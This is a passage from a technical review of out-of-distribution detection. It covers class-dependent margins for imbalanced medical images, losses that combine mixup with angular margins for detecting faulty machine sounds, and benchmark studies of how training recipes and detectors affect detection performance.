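CIFAR has the same number of images in every class, so treating the classes equally is reasonable. Medical collections often contain thousands of images of a common condition and a few dozen of a rare one. The features of rare classes tend to be scattered and close to decision boundaries, so a detector easily mistakes a rare disease for an unknown one.

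The usual measures can hide this failure because a threshold that accepts 95% of ID test images can reject every image of a rare disease that makes up 3% of them. Small classes are also a problem for the nearest-neighbour score. With $k = 50$, an image from a class with 20 training images has its fiftieth neighbour in another class, so it looks unfamiliar even if its own class is compact.

Vishal, Aditya and colleagues (2026), in *DMDSC*, argue that a uniform margin fails in both directions. It can be too small for a rare class, which needs more room to stay distinct from unknown inputs, and larger than a common class needs, which makes training unstable. They fix the class centres at evenly spaced points on a sphere of radius 100 and give class $c$ the margin

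$$m_c = m_{\min} + (m_{\max}-m_{\min})\left(1-\frac{n_c}{\sum_j n_j}\right)$$

where $n_c$ is the number of training images in the class. One loss term pulls each feature vector $f$ towards its own centre $s_y$. Another penalises $f$ unless it is closer to that centre than to any other centre $s_c$ by the margin:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; m_y + \|f-s_y\|^2 - \|f-s_c\|^2\bigr)$$

A similar term pushes away images that belong to none of the known classes, drawn from a large auxiliary collection, so the method also trains on outliers, unlike CIDER and CASE.

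The margin rule gives rare classes larger margins than common ones, but the margins barely differ among rare classes. With $m_{\min}=35$ and $m_{\max}=55$, classes of 900, 90 and 10 images get margins of 37.0, 53.2 and 54.8. The published formula also applies these margins to squared distances, which are much larger than the margins. Two centres are about 141 apart when there are many classes, and a margin of 55 moves the boundary between them by only 0.2. With plain distances it would move by 27.5. Unless the code differs from the formula, the margins can have only a very small effect.

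Vishal and colleagues tested the method on four medical image sets, with some classes held out as unknown. The closest competitor, UCDSC, uses the same fixed centres with a uniform margin:

| Image set | AUROC, uniform margin | AUROC, class-dependent margin |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 89.93% | 91.12% |
| Retinal scans | 78.11% | 82.73% |
| Skin lesions | 81.33% | 81.44% |
| Breast tissue | 71.03% | 71.90% |

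Vishal and colleagues got their largest gain, on retinal scans, with both margin terms switched off, so the margins did not contribute to it. With the terms on, AUROC was at most 80.29%. In a more direct test, they removed images from a balanced skin dataset to make its class sizes uneven, then compared their method with DSC, an older method with a uniform margin. When the largest class had 10 times as many images as the smallest, their method's AUROC was about the same as DSC's (68.0% against 68.22%). At 100 times, it was higher (62.59% against 60.18%). Their method therefore had an advantage only under severe imbalance, where both detectors were weak.

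Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026), in *MARVEL*, use a margin that depends on both classes in a comparison. If $\pi_c$ is the share of training images in class $c$ and $f_c$ is its logit, the loss for an image of class $y$ is

$$L = \log\Bigl(1+\sum_{c\neq y}\exp\bigl(f_c-f_y+b\log\tfrac{\pi_c}{\pi_y}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

where $b$ sets the strength of the margin. In their training sets, the commonest class has 50 times as many images as the rarest. At $b=1$, an image of the rarest class must beat the commonest class by an extra $\log 50$, or 3.9, to reach the same loss as without the margin. An image of the commonest class gets an allowance of 3.9 in the opposite comparison. This rule also separates rare classes from each other, since classes of 90 and 10 images differ by a margin of 2.2.

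The model averages the class probabilities of three classifiers that share features and use $b$ values of 0, 1 and 2, respectively. Their logits come from the von Mises–Fisher distribution and approach plain cosines when a class is highly concentrated. In the published formula, these logits always lie between −1 and 1, so the logits of two classes can differ by at most 2. Without an added scale, no image of the rarest class can overcome a margin of 3.9.

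For detection, each of the three classifiers has an extra class for outliers, and a fourth classifier only separates known images from outliers. All of them train on everyday photographs from ImageNet as outliers. Anudeep and Sundaresan report average reductions in FPR95 of 8.45 points for retinal photographs, 13.02 for skin lesions and 36.90 for colorectal tissue, compared with earlier methods. The retinal results show how much the kind of OOD image matters:

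| OOD images | AUROC, best earlier method on that set | AUROC, MARVEL |
|---|---|---|
| Eye conditions absent from training | 58.67% | 59.85% |
| Ultra-wide-field retinal photographs | 96.16% | 99.85% |
| Cross-sectional retinal scans | 99.99% | 100.00% |
| Artificially corrupted images | 87.51% | 95.75% |
| Everyday photographs | 100.00% | 100.00% |

Everyday photographs are easy to detect because the model trained on similar ones. The corrupted images still show known conditions, so OpenOOD would count them as ID. Only the first row tests whether the model can tell a new disease from a rare known one, and there it does little better than chance. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known cases, it also accepts 91.15% of unknown ones. The comparison with earlier methods changes the classifier, the margins and the use of outliers at once, so it can't show how much the margins contribute.

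## Mixup and angular margins combined in anomalous sound detection

Anomalous sound detection means deciding from a recording whether a machine is running normally or has a fault. Researchers have combined mixup with an angular margin in a single loss for this task. They have also found that a network that maps a machine's normal sounds closer together can map the faulty ones close to them too.

### Checking a sound against its machine

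*Description and Discussion on DCASE2020 Challenge Task2* (Koizumi, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2020) presents the first benchmark for anomalous sound detection, set up as part of DCASE, a series of audio research competitions. Entrants could train only on normal recordings and then had to detect unknown kinds of faults. Forty teams made 117 submissions.

The dataset covers fans, pumps, slide rails, valves, toy cars and toy conveyors, 41 individual machines in all, in recordings of about ten seconds. Each recording comes with the identity of its machine. A network can therefore learn to tell the 41 machines apart, which requires no faulty examples. If $c$ is the stated machine, the anomaly score is

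$$A(x) = -\log p_c(x)$$

and a high score flags a fault. Suppose a recording of fan 3 gets a probability of 0.05 for fan 3 and 0.94 for fan 5. Its anomaly score is 3.0, so the detector would probably flag it. A detector that used the maximum softmax probability would see 0.94 and accept it.

Anomalous sound detection is OOD detection because the training data comes from machines in good order and the faulty sounds do not. It differs from rejecting unseen image classes because a faulty fan 3 still belongs to the class "fan 3". It would count as ID under OpenOOD's rule for images, which is based only on the true class. The faults are also all near-OOD, and often faint compared with the factory noise in the recording.

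The detector is also given the class that the input should belong to. Wilkinghoff, Imoto and Tan (2026), in *How Much Does Machine Identity Matter in Anomalous Sound Detection*, measured how much this information helps. They withheld the machine's identity and gave each recording its lowest anomaly score across all known machines. They measured performance as an average of AUROC and partial AUROC (which covers only false alarm rates up to 10%). It fell only from 70.31% to 69.66% for a system trained to distinguish machines, and from 65.69% to 63.53% for a system built on a general pretrained audio model. This test still differs from open-set classification, where new classes appear, because the set of machines stays fixed.

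In *Anomalous Sound Detection using Spectral-Temporal Information Fusion*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2022) showed that an angular margin can help with this task. Their network, STgram-MFN, combines a spectrogram with features computed from the raw waveform. Replacing cross-entropy with ArcFace, at a margin of 0.7 radians (40°) and a scale of 30, raised average AUROC from 89.68% to 92.36%. The gain was larger on the hardest machines. The lowest AUROC among machines of each type, averaged over the six types, rose from 76.04% to 84.86%.

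Unlike the margin-trained image classifiers of Ravikumar and colleagues, this detector does well without feature length. This may be because the machine's identity is stated, so the detector only has to check whether the vector points towards that machine.

### One margin, two classes

ArcFace adds its margin to the angle of the true class, but a blend of recordings from two machines has two true classes. In *Noisy-ArcMix*, Choi and Choi (2023) proposed two ways to combine ArcFace with mixup.

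Let a blend contain a recording of machine $a$ with weight $\lambda$ and a recording of machine $b$ with weight $1-\lambda$. Write $q_k^{(a)}$ for the softmax probability of class $k$ when the loss adds the margin to the angle of class $a$:

$$q_k^{(a)} = \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_k + m\,[k=a])}}{\sum_j e^{s\cos(\theta_j + m\,[j=a])}}$$

The bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The ArcFace loss for class $a$ is then $-\log q_a^{(a)}$. ArcMix takes a weighted sum of two ArcFace losses:

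$$L_{\text{ArcMix}} = -\lambda\log q_a^{(a)} - (1-\lambda)\log q_b^{(b)}$$

Each machine gets its own softmax, with the full margin against it. Noisy-ArcMix changes the last superscript:

$$L_{\text{Noisy}} = -\lambda\log q_a^{(a)} - (1-\lambda)\log q_b^{(a)}$$

It computes one softmax, with the margin on $a$ alone, and compares the result with the mixed label. Machine $b$ no longer has a margin, and the margin on $a$ raises the probability of $b$.

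The Beta distribution is symmetric, so $\lambda$ is below one half in half of all draws. In those draws, $a$ is the quieter part of the blend, so the margin applies to the machine that contributes less. Choi and Choi call this machine's label the noise label.

Take a blend of 80% machine A and 20% machine B whose feature vector is 40° from A's direction and 60° from B's, with $s = 10$ and a margin of 17.2°:

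| Loss | Margin on | Probability of A | Probability of B | Loss value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcMix | A in one term, B in the other | 0.60 | 0.004 | 1.49 |
| Noisy-ArcMix, A drawn first | A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Noisy-ArcMix, B drawn first | B | 0.996 | 0.004 | 1.09 |

When A carries the margin, its probability of 0.60 is below the 0.8 in the label, so training turns the vector towards A. When B carries the margin, its probability of 0.004 is far below the 0.2 in the label, so training turns the same vector towards B, and the network has to find evidence of the fainter machine. Choi and Choi expect this to make the network more sensitive to small departures from a normal sound, which faults often cause.

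Noisy-ArcMix is also less strict than ArcMix on recordings that are almost pure. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value that Choi and Choi use, about 41% of the mixing weights lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1. If $\lambda$ is close to 0, the blend is nearly all machine $b$. ArcMix then behaves like ArcFace with the full margin on $b$, whereas Noisy-ArcMix puts no margin on $b$. The dominant machine therefore gets a margin in only half of the draws under Noisy-ArcMix.

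With 41 equally common machines, only about 2% of random pairs come from the same machine, so random pairing rarely produces within-class mixup here. For those pairs, the two losses are identical, and both are equivalent to applying ArcFace to a mix of two samples from the same class. The experiments do not test within-class mixup with ArcFace separately.

### Where the faulty sounds landed

Choi and Choi trained on the normal recordings of all 41 machines and tested on normal and faulty ones. They plotted the angle between each test recording's feature vector and the learned centre of its machine. With cross-entropy or ArcFace, even normal sounds were far from their centres. ArcMix brought the normal sounds close to the centres, but it also brought many faulty sounds close. Noisy-ArcMix kept most of the compactness and reduced the overlap between normal and faulty sounds.

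These are histograms, with no measure of how much the two groups overlap, but the detection results point the same way. The table gives AUROC for three losses on the same network, TASTgram-MFN, which extends the earlier one with a feature that emphasises important moments in the recording:

| Machine type | ArcFace | ArcMix | Noisy-ArcMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | 95.46% | 96.43% | 98.32% |
| Pump | 93.41% | 93.12% | 95.44% |
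| Slide rail | 99.78% | 99.08% | 99.53% |
| Valve | 99.71% | 99.22% | 99.95% |
| Toy car | 95.78% | 95.54% | 96.76% |
| Toy conveyor | 73.16% | 70.89% | 77.90% |
| Average | 92.88% | 92.38% | 94.65% |

ArcMix produced tighter classes than ArcFace but detected faults slightly worse on five of the six types. This is the clearest case so far of compactness failing to help a detector. Because the average difference is only half a point and Choi and Choi report no repeated runs, it is safer to conclude that the extra compactness brought no gain rather than that it hurt detection.

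Noisy-ArcMix improved on ArcFace for every machine type except slide rails, where all three losses scored above 99%. Most of the advantage over earlier work comes from the loss rather than the new network. Switching from ArcFace to Noisy-ArcMix added 1.91 points on the older network and 1.77 on the new one, while the new network added about half a point with either loss. The ablation doesn't include a network trained with mixup but no margin, so it can't show whether the margin is still needed once the recordings are mixed.

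Mixup may explain why faulty sounds are drawn towards class centres. ArcMix strongly pulls a recording that is 90% fan 3 and 10% another machine towards the centre of fan 3, which teaches the network to treat faint foreign sounds as unimportant. A worn bearing also adds a faint foreign sound, so the network may disregard it as well.

Noisy-ArcMix could reduce the overlap by making the network attend to the minor sound, as Choi and Choi argue, or simply by leaving the margin off the dominant machine half the time. Training ArcMix with a smaller margin would help to distinguish these explanations, as would training a version of Noisy-ArcMix that always puts the margin on the dominant machine.

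### The compactness theorem

Wilkinghoff and Kurth (2023), in *Why do Angular Margin Losses work well for Semi-Supervised Anomalous Sound Detection?*, proved that the compactness comes from the form of the angular margin loss. They compared this loss with the compactness loss, a standard way to train on normal data alone, which minimises the squared distance between each feature vector and a centre.

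For a feature vector $z$ and centres $c_k$ of length 1, each cosine equals $1 - \tfrac12\|z - c_k\|^2$. Substituting this into the softmax loss for a recording of class $i$, and treating the scale $s$ as fixed during each step, gives the gradient

$$\nabla L = \frac{s}{2}\Bigl(\nabla\|z-c_i\|^2 - \sum_k p_k\,\nabla\|z-c_k\|^2\Bigr)$$

The first part is the gradient of the compactness loss, multiplied by $s/2$. The second part pushes the vector away from every centre, in proportion to the probability of that class. Because the probabilities sum to one, the two parts combine into

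$$\nabla L = \frac{s}{2}\sum_{k\neq i} p_k\,\bigl(\nabla\|z-c_i\|^2 - \nabla\|z-c_k\|^2\bigr)$$

so a recording affects training only as long as some other class has a noticeable probability.

The theorem on angular margin losses assumes a margin of zero. Wilkinghoff and Kurth use AdaCos, which adjusts the scale during training instead of adding a margin, so their result is strictly about the normalised softmax. It extends easily to ArcFace, where the margin strengthens the pull towards the vector's own centre. The full theorem also allows several centres per class and covers mixup, where the gradient contains a second pull, towards the other machine's centre.

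The push away from other classes matters because the compactness loss has a trivial solution. A network that maps every input to the centre has zero loss but detects no anomalies. A network that has to distinguish classes can't do that. But Wilkinghoff and Kurth point out that a perfect classifier would map every recording of a machine to that machine's centre, which is a trivial solution for each class separately. This would include recordings of a faulty machine that is still recognisable. They think real networks don't reach this solution because the classification task is too difficult. The theorem therefore describes how normal sounds become compact, and is compatible with the overlap that Choi and Choi observed.

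To check the theorem, Wilkinghoff and Kurth measured the compactness loss after every epoch while training with the AdaCos loss. The two losses fell together, with and without mixup, which confirms the compactness half of the theorem. The separation between classes was there before training began. The squared distance to the other classes' centres stayed at 2 throughout, because the centres were fixed random directions in 256 dimensions and so almost at right angles to each other.

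A second experiment compared detection with different losses and different numbers of classes. The data came from the 2022 edition of the challenge, in which machine settings or background noise can change between training and testing. The table gives AUROC averaged over five runs:

| Loss | Classes | Development set | Evaluation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness | 1 | 55.1% | 50.9% |
| Compactness | 7 machine types | 65.0% | 59.3% |
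| Compactness | 42 types and subsets | 76.4% | 66.3% |
| Compactness | 342, including machine settings | 78.1% | 70.9% |
| Compactness and cross-entropy | 342 | 79.0% | 71.9% |
| AdaCos | 342 | 79.2% | 73.2% |

Training with a compactness loss on a single class gives results close to chance. Going from one class to 342 adds 20 points or more, while changing the loss at 342 classes adds one or two. Wilkinghoff and Kurth attribute this to factory noise. One-class training doesn't require the network to separate the machine's sound from its surroundings, but a classifier learns to ignore noise that all the classes share because it doesn't help to tell them apart. This explanation assumes that the noise is not specific to a class. If each machine had its own background noise, the network could identify machines by that noise alone.

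The choice of classes therefore contributes much more to these systems' success than the angular form of the loss. On data from the 2023 edition, AdaCos and the sum of compactness and cross-entropy scored within a point of each other on both sets.

### Margins set by the mixing ratio

Another way to handle two true classes is to divide the margin between them. Thienpondt, Madhu and Demuynck (2023), in *Margin-Mixup*, did this for speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. They use a single softmax with the angles

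$$\hat\theta_a = \theta_a + \lambda m, \qquad \hat\theta_b = \theta_b + (1-\lambda)m$$

and the usual mixed label. For a blend of 90% A and 10% B with a margin of 40°, A gets a margin of 36° and B gets 4°. The dominant class always carries most of the margin, unlike in Noisy-ArcMix.

Thienpondt and colleagues wanted to recognise speakers when two people talk at once. Their method, which divides the margin between the two speakers in a mixed example, lowered the equal error rate of a ResNet-34 on overlapping speech from 21.11% to 11.85%. This is the error rate at which false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. On single speakers it barely changed, from 0.63% to 0.66%. Dividing the margin worked better than giving it all to the first speaker while keeping the mixed label, which is the same loss as Noisy-ArcMix and gave an error rate of 13.15% on overlapping speech. This advantage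 may not carry over to machine sounds, because each machine recording contains a single machine, while the overlapping test speech contains two speakers.

*Integrating Mixup and ArcFace for enhanced anomalous sound detection* (2024), from the same institute as Noisy-ArcMix, KAIST, brought margins that depend on the mixing ratio to machine sounds. According to Zhao, Yang and colleagues, in *Elastic Additive Angular Margin Loss Integrated with Mixup for Anomalous Sound Detection*, the method averages each class's logit with the margin and its logit without the margin, weighted by the mixing ratio. For class $a$ that would be

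$$f_a = s\bigl[\lambda\cos(\theta_a+m) + (1-\lambda)\cos\theta_a\bigr]$$

This is close to scaling the margin. At 30° from the class direction, with a margin of 40° and $\lambda = 0.9$, the bracket is 0.39, and scaling the margin to 36° gives 0.41. The KAIST researchers claim a significant improvement over Noisy-ArcMix on the 2020 data. In the comparison that Zhao and colleagues compiled, their method has an AUROC of 94.67% and Noisy-ArcMix has 94.65%. The difference is only 0.02 points, and the newer method also changed how the network pools its features over time and frequency, so the result is not evidence that the new loss is better.

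Zhao and colleagues presented their own method at the APSIPA conference in 2025. They take the divided margin of Thienpondt and colleagues and add a random element, because some machines vary more than others and a fixed margin may not suit all of them. For each blend they draw the two margins from normal distributions:

$$m_a \sim \mathcal N\bigl(\lambda m,\,(\lambda\sigma)^2\bigr), \qquad m_b \sim \mathcal N\bigl((1-\lambda)m,\,((1-\lambda)\sigma)^2\bigr)$$

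Their best version uses $m = 1.1$ radians, or 63°, and $\sigma = 0.0125$. The next table compares losses on the network of Liu and colleagues, with the Noisy-ArcMix row taken from Choi and Choi:

| Training | Margin $m$ | AUROC | Partial AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, no mixup | 1.1 | 93.08% | 86.61% |
| Noisy-ArcMix | 0.7 | 94.27% | 88.73% |
| Divided margin | 0.7 | 94.24% | 88.62% |
| Divided margin | 1.0 | 94.96% | 89.61% |
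| Divided margin | 1.1 | 94.84% | 89.73% |
| Divided margin with random element | 1.1 | 95.03% | 89.95% |

Mixup with a divided margin adds 1.76 points of AUROC to ArcFace at the same margin, close to the gain that Choi and Choi report. How the loss assigns the margin seems to matter little for machine sounds, since the divided margin and Noisy-ArcMix perform almost equally at a margin of 0.7. Raising the margin adds about half a point.

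The benefit of the random element is doubtful. It adds 0.19 points at $m = 1.1$, and only 0.07 over the fixed divided margin at $m = 1.0$. A $\sigma$ of 0.0125 radians is 0.7°, far less than the 6° steps between the margins that Zhao and colleagues compared. Even a whole step sometimes changed AUROC by less than 0.2 points. They also compared the margins on the same test recordings they used for the final result, so the best values are probably a little optimistic.

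### Is a tight class worth having?

Zhao and colleagues found the same kind of overlap as Choi and Choi, but without mixup. When they raised the ArcFace margin from 0.7 to 1.1, the normal sounds of each machine clustered more tightly, but their angles overlapped more with those of the faulty sounds. They reason that when a large margin trains the network to ignore differences within a machine's normal sounds, the network also ignores the differences that reveal a fault. Mixup with the divided margin kept the classes tight and reduced the overlap. Adding the random element loosened the classes slightly but raised AUROC.

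The scores for plain ArcFace fit this account less well. It reached 93.08% at a margin of 1.1, while Liu and colleagues had reported 92.36% at 0.7. The figures come from different training runs, so they don't show that the larger margin helps, but they are also no evidence that the added overlap did harm. The plots show counts on a logarithmic scale, which makes a few overlapping recordings look like many.

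Shin and Lee (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of Proxy Tasks for Anomalous Sound Detection*, cast more serious doubt on the value of the margin. They trained five ResNets of different depths to identify machines, once with cross-entropy and once with ArcFace, and tested the resulting features on nine machine types. With a Mahalanobis distance fitted to normal sounds, AUROC was 59.77–62.98% for cross-entropy and 55.05–56.62% for ArcFace. They also trained linear classifiers on labelled normal and faulty recordings to see how much information about faults the features contain. Over all three tests, cross-entropy was better in 14 of 15 comparisons, and again in 14 of 15 with a second family of networks.

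Liu and colleagues got the opposite result, perhaps partly because they scored recordings differently. They used the probability of each recording's stated machine, which depends on the angles that ArcFace had trained. Shin and Lee discarded the classification layer and fitted one mean and one covariance to all the normal training data. If the features form several tight clusters, one per machine, their common mean lies in the empty space between them, and a faulty sound that lands there looks normal. Detection would then get worse as the network separated the machines better. But the linear classifiers, which don't use this mean, also did worse with ArcFace features, so scoring can't be the whole explanation. Training for tighter clusters may also have removed some of the information about faults.

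The three studies that combine mixup with a margin for machine sounds all report results on the 2020 data, and the challenge has since become harder. Since 2023, its evaluation has used machine types absent from the development data. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2* (2025) points out that this rules out tuning a system separately for each machine type. A team therefore can't choose a margin of 1.1 over 0.7 by comparing AUROC on the machines its system will monitor. The organisers also began to supply optional recordings of the clean machine or of the noise alone, and *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (2026) describes the latest edition as "noise-aware".

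## Benchmark comparisons of training methods

Most of the gains described so far come from papers that each used their own networks, test images and baselines. The figures for CIDER, for example, differ between papers. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 test many networks or detectors under a common protocol. They cover ordinary mixup, a supervised contrastive loss and a prototype loss, but not within-class mixup or an additive angular margin, so they cannot confirm the average AUROC gains of 4.68% and 3.42% that Ravikumar and colleagues report for those last two methods.

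### What a controlled comparison holds fixed

A controlled comparison of training methods changes only the training method. The ID data, OOD test sets and detectors must stay the same, and so must the architecture, because a larger network may detect OOD inputs better whatever its loss. Tuning effort is harder to equalise. If researchers try twenty settings of a new loss and only one of cross-entropy, part of the gain may come from the extra search.

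OpenOOD standardises much of this. It supplies code for the networks and detectors, the image sets, and fixed divisions into training, validation and test images. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, list the test sets for three of its benchmarks:

| ID set | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
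| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-200 uses 200 of ImageNet's classes. NINCO's images were inspected by hand to remove any that show an object from a known class.

The benchmark's default training schedule is 100 epochs for the CIFAR sets and 90 for ImageNet-200. It also sets aside OOD validation images for choosing a detector's settings. Researchers still decide how thoroughly to tune a new loss and which score to pair it with, and both choices can change the result.

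### Accuracy and detection in 56 networks

Krumpl and colleagues applied 21 post-hoc detectors to each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained with ImageNet as the ID data but with different training recipes. The recipes include data augmentation, contrastive learning, adversarial training and recent methods for high accuracy. None of the networks was optimised for OOD detection. Five of the eight OOD sets are those listed for ImageNet-200. The other three are MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a set of artificial images that imitate problems such as sensor failure.

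Krumpl and colleagues found almost no correlation overall between a classifier's accuracy and its ability to detect OOD inputs, although researchers often assume that more accurate classifiers detect them better. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other and 0 if they are unrelated. Over all the networks, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.04. It was 0.38 for networks with accuracies up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, and −0.082 for more accurate networks.

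Krumpl and colleagues report that the decline above 76.19% is statistically significant, but it is very weak. Squaring the correlation of −0.082 gives 0.007, so accuracy explains less than 1% of the variation in the AUROC rankings. A correlation this small would not be significant for a few dozen networks, so they presumably counted every combination of network, detector and OOD set as a separate observation, although these observations are not independent.

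Below 76.19% accuracy, the rise in mean AUROC with accuracy comes mainly from adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. The network trained with the strongest alterations had an accuracy of 54.55% and a mean AUROC of 70.62%. A network from the same collection trained with alterations of strength zero, which amounts to standard training, had an accuracy of 75.90% and a mean AUROC of 88.90%. Adversarial training changes the features in many ways, so lower accuracy isn't necessarily what made detection worse.

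Networks with nearly equal accuracy can differ considerably in out-of-distribution detection. AutoAugment, which applies a learned choice of image transformations, reached 77.52% accuracy and a mean AUROC of 89.54%, and AugMix reached 77.63% and 89.72%. Ordinary mixup had similar accuracy, at 77.55%, but a mean AUROC of only 84.13%.

AugMix is the method in the study most similar to within-class mixup. It blends several altered versions of one image and keeps the label, so it doesn't use soft labels. The AugMix network's AUROC is 0.8 points higher than that of the zero-strength network. But AugMix also adds a loss term that rewards consistent predictions across the altered versions, and its network trained for 180 epochs, so the blending may not explain the difference.

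### Why accuracy helps some detectors

A detector can confuse OOD images with ID images that the classifier gets wrong. Krumpl and colleagues therefore compared OOD images separately with correctly classified and misclassified ID images:

| Detector | AUROC, correct ID against OOD | AUROC, misclassified ID against OOD | AUROC, correct ID against misclassified ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 90.72% | 67.70% | 84.75% |
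| Nearest neighbour | 89.13% | 83.96% | 63.15% |
| Gram matrices | 89.67% | 89.66% | 50.03% |

The overall AUROC is an average of the figures for correct and misclassified ID images, weighted by their shares. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy, then

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{misclassified}}$$

If the two component figures stay fixed, raising accuracy from 60% to 76% adds 3.7 points for the softmax probability and almost nothing for the Gram-matrix detector. Raising accuracy from 76.19% to 80.92%, the highest among the 56 networks, adds another 1.1 points for the softmax probability. A training recipe can easily cancel this small gain by making correctly classified images harder to distinguish from OOD images.

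The detectors therefore do more than find the classifier's mistakes. How well they separated OOD images from in-distribution images generally depended on whether the classifier had labelled the latter correctly. In networks trained with mixup or CutMix, however, all 21 detectors separated OOD images from correctly classified and misclassified images about equally well.

### Mixup and CutMix on ImageNet

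CutMix pastes a rectangular patch of one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. RegMixup, which Pinto and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds the mixup loss to the standard loss, so the network also trains on unmixed images. The TorchVision 2 recipe combines mixup and CutMix with label smoothing, stronger augmentation and weight averaging.

The table compares these recipes with the zero-strength network from the adversarial-training collection. AUROC and FPR95 are averages over all 21 detectors and eight OOD sets. Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy.

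| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (zero-strength alterations) | 75.90% | 3.50% | 88.90% | 42.27% |
| RegMixup | 76.69% | 2.94% | 88.14% | 45.87% |
| Mixup | 77.55% | 20.40% | 84.13% | 52.89% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 18.79% | 79.65% | 58.89% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 41.27% | 74.33% | 62.90% |
| Supervised contrastive | 77.37% | 6.53% | 79.02% | 63.43% |

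Accuracy rises and AUROC falls at each step from standard training to RegMixup, mixup, CutMix and TorchVision 2. Mixup lowers AUROC by 4.8 points, but RegMixup lowers it by only 0.8. This fits the earlier evidence that mixed labels do the most harm when the final layer learns only from them. With RegMixup, ordinary images still train the network to give high confidence to familiar inputs, and its low calibration error is consistent with this. However, RegMixup's title claims better out-of-distribution robustness, and these averages show no improvement in detection.

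Krumpl and colleagues report standard deviations of 6 to 12 points for these six networks, but these figures describe variation among detectors and OOD sets. The study includes only one network per recipe, so it can't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

To explain the decline, Krumpl and colleagues examined the features of the original ResNet-50 and the mixup, CutMix and TorchVision 2 networks. They measured the total variance, the average length and its variation, the share of values close to zero, and the participation ratio. The last is an estimate of how many directions the features effectively use. If the variance along the main directions is $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, it is

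$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Ten directions with equal variance give 10, while one dominant direction gives a value close to 1.

Mixup reduced the variance, the feature length and the participation ratio. CutMix reduced variance and length slightly further and produced more values near zero. With TorchVision 2, variance and length collapsed, and the share of values near zero rose more than a hundredfold. The distribution of the largest logit also became narrower, and its values for ID and OOD images overlapped more. With images from iNaturalist as the OOD set, FPR95 changed as follows:

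| Detector | Original ResNet-50 | Mixup | CutMix | TorchVision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 30.62% | 57.70% | 70.93% | 77.52% |
| ReAct | 16.75% | 40.46% | 58.51% | 88.55% |

In the original network, OOD images have lower but more variable activations than ID images, and ReAct exploits this by capping the largest activations. The pattern is weaker in networks trained with mixup or CutMix, so ReAct loses much of its advantage.

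These results don't show that compact classes are bad for detection, because total variance includes the distances between classes as well as the spread within each class. Halving the length of every feature vector would cut total variance to a quarter without changing the angles or, in a classifier without biases, the ranking by largest logit. Shrinking alone therefore can't explain the overlap. Testing the hypothesis about compact classes would require measuring the spread within classes and the distance between them separately.

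The supervised contrastive network is more relevant, because its loss pulls the features of each class together. Its mean AUROC on ImageNet, averaged over 21 detectors, is nearly 10 points below that of standard training. Sun and colleagues got a large improvement from a similar loss on CIFAR-10, but they used the nearest-neighbour score, which suits this training. Many of the 21 detectors use logits or activation patterns instead, and the recipe trains the classification layer only after the contrastive stage. The low average therefore doesn't rule out a good result for an individual detector.

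### Which detectors hold up

Krumpl and colleagues also divided the variation in AUROC among its sources. The type of OOD set accounted for 34.22%. The combination of network and detector accounted for 21.05%, compared with 9.69% for the network alone and 7.08% for the detector alone. When they left out the near-OOD sets, on which most detectors perform poorly, the combination's share rose to about a third. A training method can therefore improve results with one detector and worsen them with another, even if it hardly changes the average across detectors.

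SCALE, which rescales activations, had the best mean rank over the 56 networks, at 5.15, followed by the Gram-matrix detector at 6.54. But SCALE, ReAct and the related method ASH performed best or nearly best on the original ResNet-50, and their performance varied widely on the other networks. Researchers usually develop such detectors on the original ResNet-50 and may have fitted them to its activation pattern.

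The Gram-matrix detector's AUROC was on average only 1.74 points lower than on the original network, and fDBD's was 2.17 points lower. fDBD's small drop here makes it somewhat more plausible that an implementation fault caused its collapse in Choi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 mixup experiment.

For heavily regularised networks, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours, Gram matrices and relative Mahalanobis distance. They found the same division between detectors in four vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. The transformers were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at OOD detection.

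### One trained network, two opposite scores

A training method can also look excellent or useless depending on the detector. Abrahao (2026), in *GEODE*, compared several methods on OpenOOD with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROC on the near-OOD sets:

| Training | Softmax probability | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.03% | 90.64% |
| ConfBranch | 87.56% | 89.90% |
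| VOS | 87.62% | 90.24% |
| LogitNorm | 89.74% | 89.68% |
| RotPred | 92.54% | 89.67% |
| PFS | 93.75% | 14.38% |

ConfBranch adds an output that estimates the network's confidence, VOS creates artificial outliers in feature space, and RotPred also trains the network to predict how far an image has been rotated. PFS trains on real outliers. None of these methods improved the nearest-neighbour score over standard training, even those that clearly improved the softmax probability.

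PFS pushes the features of outliers into the null space of the last layer, the set of directions that have no effect on any logit. If the layer has no biases, an outlier's logits then all approach zero and its softmax probabilities become nearly equal, which explains the high AUROC with the softmax probability. CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern, with an AUROC of 87.86% for the softmax probability and 19.84% for nearest neighbours.

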